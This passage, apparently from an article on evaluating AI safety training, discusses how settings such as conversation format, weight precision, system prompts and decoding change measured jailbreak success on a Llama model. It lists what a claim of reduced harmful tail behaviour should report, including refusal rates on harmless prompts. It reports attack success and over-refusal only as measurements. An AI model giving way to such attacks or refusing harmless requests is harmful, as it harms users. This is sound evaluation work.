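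Small technical choices can affect results as much as the method under test. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on the same Llama model with several reasonable settings, which differed in details such as conversation format and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, lowered the rate to 47%.

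Decoding choices can hide the tail. Greedy decoding misses some harmful answers, and a short limit on answer length could cut others off before they turn harmful.

Beyer and colleagues accept that a small dataset can still show an effect if it is large enough. A fall from 56% unsafe answers to 4% on a few hundred prompts is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a small change in the worst 1% could easily be.

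### What a tail claim should report

A credible claim that training shortened the tail should include at least the following, for both the reference model and the trained one:

- **Scoring:** the judge's version, instructions, scale and cutoff, and results from a second judge that played no part in training.
- **Human checks:** labels for the flagged answers, or a random sample of them, and for some of the answers that the judge passed. The passed sample should include answers that the second judge flagged, because a purely random sample will rarely contain any harm.
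- **Prompts and sampling:** the number and source of the prompts, any overlap with the training data, the number of answers per prompt, the temperature and the length limit.
- **Uncertainty:** a tail measure and threshold chosen before seeing the results, with a confidence interval and separate results for each training seed.
- **Usefulness:** helpfulness on ordinary requests and the refusal rate on harmless prompts that look harmful.
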